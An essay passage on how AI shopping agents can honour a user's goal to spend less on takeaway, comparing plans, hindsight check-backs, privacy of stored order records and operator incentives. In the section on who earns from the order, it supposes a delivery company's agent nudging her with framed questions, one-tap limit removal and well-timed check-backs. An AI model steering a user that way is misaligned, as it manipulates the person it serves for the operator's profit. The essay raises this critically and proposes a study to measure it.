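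A plan restricts her less. She might decide that if she gets home late on a Friday, she will heat a lasagna, and the agent can add one to Thursday's groceries. Such if-then plans have modest effects on average, but the agent can make sure the food is there as well as remind her. The plan also makes her behavior more informative, because if she orders curry with a lasagna in the freezer, lack of food at home can't be the reason. The worst outcome is that she pays for both every week and spends more than before.

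Checking back later is the only one of the six designs that collects her opinion after she knows the result. At the end of the month, the agent could show her what she spent and ask whether she wants the next month to go the same way. Her answer can show that the agent was too lenient, or that it was too strict and she missed her Fridays. Experiments with hindsight feedback suggest that such answers can differ greatly from what people say at the time. But she has already spent the money by then, which matters much more for a car than for a curry.

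Ellis and Huang's experiment compares instructions with records but does not test commitments or plans. The evidence for commitments and plans comes mostly from studies of people without AI agents, so it is uncertain how well they would work when the same agent proposes a limit and places the orders.

### Who sees the record and who earns from the order

Every design except following the latest instruction requires the agent to remember something about her, and some require it to remember a lot. A year of food orders can reveal an illness, a religion or which evenings she is home alone. KIberblick describes a Model Spec case in which a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. By the same principle, an agent that helps the woman write to her partner about their budget shouldn't list her Friday orders unless she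 asks it to.

An agent can partly replace questions with records, so one that asks less usually has to store more. The lottery experiment suggests a compromise, since two well-selected choices predicted as much as a written prompt. If that holds for shopping, an agent could ask the shopper to pick one meal from each of a few carefully selected pairs, without using the rest of her history.

The agent's operator may also gain more from one answer than another. A delivery company earns nothing when she eats the lasagna, so it could ask "The usual?" instead of "Is tonight an exception?", let her lift the spending limit with one tap, or check back just after a good meal rather than when the bill arrives. It could defend all of these choices as respect for her revealed preferences.

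The published policies only partly protect her. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to foster engagement that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but they also want it to respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that deploy it. Under OpenAI's rules, as Newsroom America summarizes them, developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. If the delivery company instructs its agent to promote Friday offers, that instruction outranks the agent's guess that she would prefer not to see them.

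She would have less to worry about with an agent from a company that sells no food and takes no commission. Researchers could measure the difference by randomly assigning people who want to spend less on takeaway to use either a delivery company's agent or an independent one. After three months, they could compare the two groups' spending and ask participants whether they were glad they had spent that amount.
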